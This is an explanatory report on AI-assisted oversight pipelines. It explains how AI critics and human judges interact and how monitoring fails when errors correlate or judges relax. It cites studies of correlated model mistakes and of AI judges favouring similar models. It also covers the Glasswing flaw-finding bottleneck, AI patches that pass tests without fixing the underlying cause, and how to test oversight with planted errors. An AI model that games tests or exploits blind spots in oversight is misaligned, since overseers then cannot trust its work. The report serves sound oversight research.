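| Judges of AI arguments | Persuasiveness of the AI | Weaker AI | Yes with one adviser, no with two opposing ones | One-sided persuasion | Judges did better with stronger debaters |

Only three of the cases compare a better AI with a worse one, and each has a weakness. The small difference in how often recruiters decided correctly could be due to chance. The harmful update occurred in a game where the AI's errors followed a simple rule. More persuasive advisers lowered judges' accuracy in experiments that made the advisers argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the other five cases, researchers added AI help, moved it or changed its form. Those cases can show that a particular arrangement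 works badly, but not that a more capable AI would make it worse.

Even fewer experiments vary the help given at two stages. Among the main experiments, only the one by Huang and colleagues gave some teams AI help at one stage, some at another and some at both. Anyone who builds oversight from an AI, a critic and a judge therefore has little direct evidence about how improvements at different stages combine.

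### Why gains do not add up along a chain

When a critic checks an AI's answers and a judge decides, a wrong answer passes only if both miss it:

wrong answers that pass = e × c × j

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers that the critic misses, and j is the share of the critic's misses that the judge also misses. The formula leaves out right answers that the judge rejects.

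Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a better critic replaces one that misses half of them.

| | Critic misses | Judge misses, of those | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original critic | 50% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Better critic, judge's miss rate unchanged | 30% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Better critic, judge at the break-even point | 30% | 67% | 2.0% |
| Better critic, relaxed judge | 30% | 90% | 2.7% |

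If the judge relaxes enough to miss 90% of the remaining errors, the better critic makes the final result worse. The 90% is an assumption. Some AI judges did check much less often once they had a critic, but without measurable harm.

Even if the judge's miss rate stays at 40%, testing the critic alone overstates the benefit. Without a judge, the better critic reduces missed errors from 5% to 3%, a gain of two percentage points. With the judge, the gain is only 0.8 points, because the judge was already catching most of the errors that the better critic now finds.

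The judge's miss rate can also rise when the judge is as careful as before. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The original critic misses 50 of them, and the judge misses 20 of those 50. A better critic catches 20 more. If the judge would have caught all 20 anyway, 30 wrong answers now reach the judge, who still misses the same 20. The judge's miss rate rises from 40% to 67%, but the number of wrong answers that pass doesn't change. If the better critic had instead caught the 20 errors that the judge used to miss, its own score would be the same, but no wrong answers would pass.

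Even if the judge is just as careful, a new critic can do harm by missing errors that the old one caught. If the judge can't see any of the 30 errors that the new critic misses, 3.0% of answers end up wrong. This is the same problem as the incompatible update, one stage later.

### Improvements that the next stage can't use

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, found similar failures in systems made only of machine-learning models, where human laziness can't be the cause. The simplest explanation is that the later model is tuned to the old input. A model that has learned to correct for an earlier model's usual errors will make the wrong corrections once those errors change. Retraining it on the new input should solve that problem.

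Wu and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They call an upgrade a self-defeating improvement only if a later model gets worse even after retraining. They give three possible reasons:

- The upgrade removes information that the later model needs, or improves only information that it doesn't need.
- The later model is too simple to use the improved input.
- The later model could learn to use the improved input, but has too few training examples.

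Wu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a system that a self-driving car might use. One model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and other models used those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Upgrading the distance model reduced its average error on its own test from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two types of detector and scored them on average precision, which rewards finding real objects without raising false alarms.

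| Detector | Score with the original distance model | Score with the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first type | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, second type | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, first type | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, second type | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The improved distance model was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones. Most of the cars were far away, which probably explains why the car detectors got worse. The drops were only about one point, though, small enough that chance differences in training could have contributed.

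The large drop for pedestrians is more surprising, because the test covered only people within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. But the detectors had also trained on pedestrians further away, whose outlines had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed these distant pedestrians from the training data, the upgrade raised the first detector's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and the second's from 44.1 to 46.1. The first detector's score was still no higher than it had been before the upgrade and the change to the training data.

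A human judge could run into the same problems. A critic might get better at finding small faults but worse at finding the serious ones the judge needs to know about. It might also describe faults in terms the judge can't follow. Practice with the new critic would not help with the first problem, just as retraining did not fix the car detectors. This is an analogy, since Wu and colleagues did not test people.

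Another failure requires two earlier models that make different mistakes and a later model that combines their answers. Suppose an upgrade makes the first model more accurate but also makes its answers identical to the second's. The later model then loses the information that only the old version of the first model provided, and its accuracy can fall.

### AI systems that make the same mistakes

There is some evidence that AI models are becoming more alike in this way. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 language models to multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers therefore measured similarity as

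(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The scores rose with the models' accuracy, so better models shared more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which means buying a critic from another company does not guarantee independent errors.

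When nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, each judge also gave higher scores to models more like itself. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The link between similarity and higher scores remained after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

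These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities. The models they tested are much weaker than those of late 2026, and the study did not include models that criticise long pieces of work. The results are therefore a reason to measure shared errors in a new pipeline, but they don't reliably estimate how large those errors will be.

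Their effect can be large. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 30% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss

0.30² + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 19.5%.

The second reviewer then misses 65% of what the first one missed, instead of 30%. An organisation that tested each reviewer separately and multiplied their miss rates would expect fewer than half the errors it actually got.

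### Advice from several AIs

A person who sees several AIs agree also has to guess how independent they are. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions about either strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each prediction, they answered, read the advice and could then change their answer. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

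People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on incomes (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% against 64%), with no significant difference on reoffending. Five AIs gave no significant improvement over one on any topic, though the result for dating came close (p = 0.064). With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

If the AIs had made independent errors, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. The actual majorities were probably less accurate, because the AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases. The fourth and fifth AIs may therefore have added little information.

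People were much more likely to follow the AIs' advice when all three agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. When people started with the right answer about someone's income and the AIs unanimously gave a wrong one, they kept their answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one AI dissented. When people started with a wrong answer and the majority of the AIs were right, they switched 90% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 46% if they were split.

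In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people who had first disagreed with the AIs ended up right slightly more often after unanimous advice than after split advice on all three topics, although Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimity as over-reliance. Following a unanimous panel is sensible if its members have different evidence but dangerous if they are near-copies, and a person reading their answers can't easily tell which is the case.

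More opinions can also be harder to use. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly change people's accuracy on any topic. A designer could show a summary of the main disagreement instead of five separate answers, but the experiment did not test this. Among another 88 people, giving three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy.

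### More findings than people can handle

An earlier stage can also produce more useful work than the next stage has time to process. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives other organisations access to its models to look for security flaws in software. Anthropic also uses the models to search open-source software and keeps a public ledger of the results. Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

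| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The security firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, so the AI's accuracy was not the main obstacle. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It has since sent many findings straight to maintainers, some of whom asked for them. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 were sent without an independent check.

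VulnCheck's critical review of the ledger, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives a lower count of 217 fixes. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 flaws that were not marked fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The two totals differ because maintainers have released patches for 629 flaws, but only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

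By either count, the bottleneck is in the later stages. VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, reports that the number of possible flaws rose by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. Patches take time, so some fixes for the recent findings will come later.

The direct reports also gave maintainers more checking to do. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still awaiting a decision. One project may not be typical, but false reports take time from real ones. If a maintainer has T hours, takes h hours to assess a report and f hours to fix a real flaw, and a share p of the reports are real, then

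flaws fixed = T × p / (h + p × f),

as long as there are more reports than the maintainer can handle.

Suppose T = 40, h = 1 and f = 7. An old tool sends 10 reports a week, of which 9 are real, and the maintainer fixes about 4.9. A new tool sends 100 reports a week, of which 30 are real. It finds more than three times as many real flaws, but the maintainer fixes only about 3.9. The loss would disappear if the maintainer could tell in advance which reports were real and serious. The AI's own severity ratings may not help much. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly.

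In Project Glasswing, finding flaws became much faster and fixing them did not keep up. This is better described as a forgone gain than as a loss, because nobody has shown that the project reduced the total number of fixes. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies find and fix in their own products.

A developer can reduce the load on the later stage by sending it less work or by automating it. KIberblick, which runs its own AI search for flaws, checks every finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports, but the checking limits how many it can send.

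Automating the repairs moves the difficulty to whoever reviews them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely blocked every route of attack while keeping the program's behavior the same. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. Newer models have replaced both models, and simpler flaws are probably easier to repair.

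### Testing the whole pipeline after an upgrade

An organisation should test each upgrade by measuring final decisions before and after it, with the people who normally make them, because a critic's score can improve while the final result gets worse. The experiments on AI updates and self-defeating improvements both support this. The test should also run long enough for habits to form, because one form of help became harmful only after fact-checkers had gained experience.

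Such tests are expensive. An organisation would need about 7,300 cases for each version of the critic to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2.0% to 2.7% in the worked example, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Someone would also have to know the right answer in every case. If the judge's task is too hard for anyone to check, the organisation could test on tasks that experts can check but the judge can't.

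A factorial test shows which combination of stages causes a problem. It tries every combination of stages with and without help. Suppose it gives these error rates:

| | No human check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| No AI critic | 10% | 4% |
| AI critic | 5% | 3% |

The critic alone cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, and the human check alone cuts it to 4%. If neither stage affected the other and they missed errors independently, together they would leave 10% × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2%. The actual figure is 3%, so the stages interact and are less effective together than their separate results predict. The cause could be that the human checks less carefully after the critic, or that the two miss some of the same errors. The separate gains of five and six points can't simply be added, because the total would exceed the original 10%.

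The product-team experiment comes close to a factorial test of AI help during search and selection. Huang and colleagues found that, compared with no AI, help raised creativity by 0.49 points when given during search, 0.13 during selection and 0.48 throughout. The two separate gains add up to 0.62, about 0.14 more than the gain from help throughout. But the standard error of that difference is about 0.21, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Teams with help throughout also had the assistant during a final review stage, which may have affected their result.

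Detecting a shortfall of that size reliably would take about 2,200 teams instead of the roughly 120 in those four groups. The number of combinations also doubles with each added stage, so a pipeline with five stages has 32. An organisation could start with the two stages it most suspects of affecting each other, such as the critic and the judge.

An organisation can monitor checking in everyday work with less effort by planting answers it knows to be wrong and counting how many pass. This measures m directly, and nobody has to establish whether every other answer is right. To measure w as well, the organisation can attach false criticism to answers it knows to be right. In the worked example, 20% of wrong answers pass with the original critic and 27% with the better critic and relaxed judge. Detecting that difference would take about 570 planted errors for each version.

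Inserting errors more often would finish the test sooner, but it would probably also make people look harder than usual. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, so a good score doesn't prove that reviewers catch subtle mistakes. The organisation must also remove every planted error before it causes harm, which may be impossible in urgent medical work. The mammography experiment with deliberate AI mistakes shows that the method can reveal a large drop in detection, but none of the eight cases tested whether regular planted errors keep people attentive.

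### Choosing what people see and when

Recording the human's view before showing the AI's prevents the AI from influencing the first judgement, and lets the organisation count how often people then correct the AI's wrong answers or reject its right ones. This step worked well in the breast-screening study ScreenTrustCAD, but people in the hiring game still followed the AI's reasons too readily. Recording the human's view first also removes much of the time AI saves, and would be a poor choice for product teams, which gained most from having AI ideas early.

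Showing people the AI's evidence before its verdict lets them reach their own conclusion first. This helped new fact-checkers, but it did not clearly help them once they had more practice. Withholding the verdict also means people miss out on good ones, so it makes most sense where people are about as accurate as the AI or better.

A critic is more useful if it has information that the judge and the first AI lack. It could run the program, consult another database or interview the applicant. The model of correlation neglect predicts that this will help, and the evidence on AI interviews supports it. Aka and colleagues tested how well candidates' records predicted success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the interview ratings raised the score by 0.18 for junior candidates, whose résumés contained little, and by 0.08 for the others. Gathering new information takes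 time or money. Using a different model with the same information takes less, but that model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

Some cases are best left to the AI alone. Human review doesn't improve accuracy on a group of cases if reviewers introduce at least as many errors as they correct. The fact-checking experiments on hybridization support automating cases where the AI is confident, although the gain over a very good AI working alone may be small. Automation also gives people more time for cases where they can help more.

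However, once people stop reviewing a group of cases, they can't notice if the AI gets worse at them. The organisation should therefore keep sending reviewers a random sample of these cases. If they find no errors in 300 randomly chosen automated decisions, the true error rate is probably below 1%, provided they would have caught any errors. Routing cases by the AI's confidence is also risky when the AI is under suspicion, as the experiment with suspicious transcripts showed.

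### Using a weaker AI on purpose

Dell'Acqua's theory implies that a firm could choose a weaker AI to keep its staff alert. The recruiter experiment mostly supports the objection that this wastes accuracy. Choosing the weaker AI might raise recruiters' accuracy by a percentage point, but using the better one well could raise it by about ten points.

Recruiters with the better AI often overruled good advice, although Big Think reports that they "blindly followed" its recommendations. The case for a weaker AI would look stronger if users of a good one stopped thinking, but a weaker AI does nothing to stop recruiters from rejecting good advice, and it also made them slower.

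In the critic-and-judge example, switching to the better critic makes the outcome worse if the judge relaxes so much that they miss 90% of the remaining errors. The organisation would benefit from the switch if it brought the judge's miss rate below 67%, even without restoring their original vigilance. Planted errors, better-targeted pay or fewer cases might achieve that, though their effect on a human judge with an AI critic is still unknown.

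Keeping an older AI makes sense as a temporary measure. If an update makes errors where users don't expect them, an organisation can delay it until users have learned where those errors occur. It can also return to the old version if a test of the whole pipeline shows harm. Sometimes the AI with lower overall accuracy gives better advice, because its confidence is a more reliable sign of whether it is right.

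Deliberately choosing a weaker critic is hardest to justify in scalable oversight, which relies on the critic to find faults that the judge would not find unaided. A more alert judge can make up for a weaker critic only on faults the judge can see.
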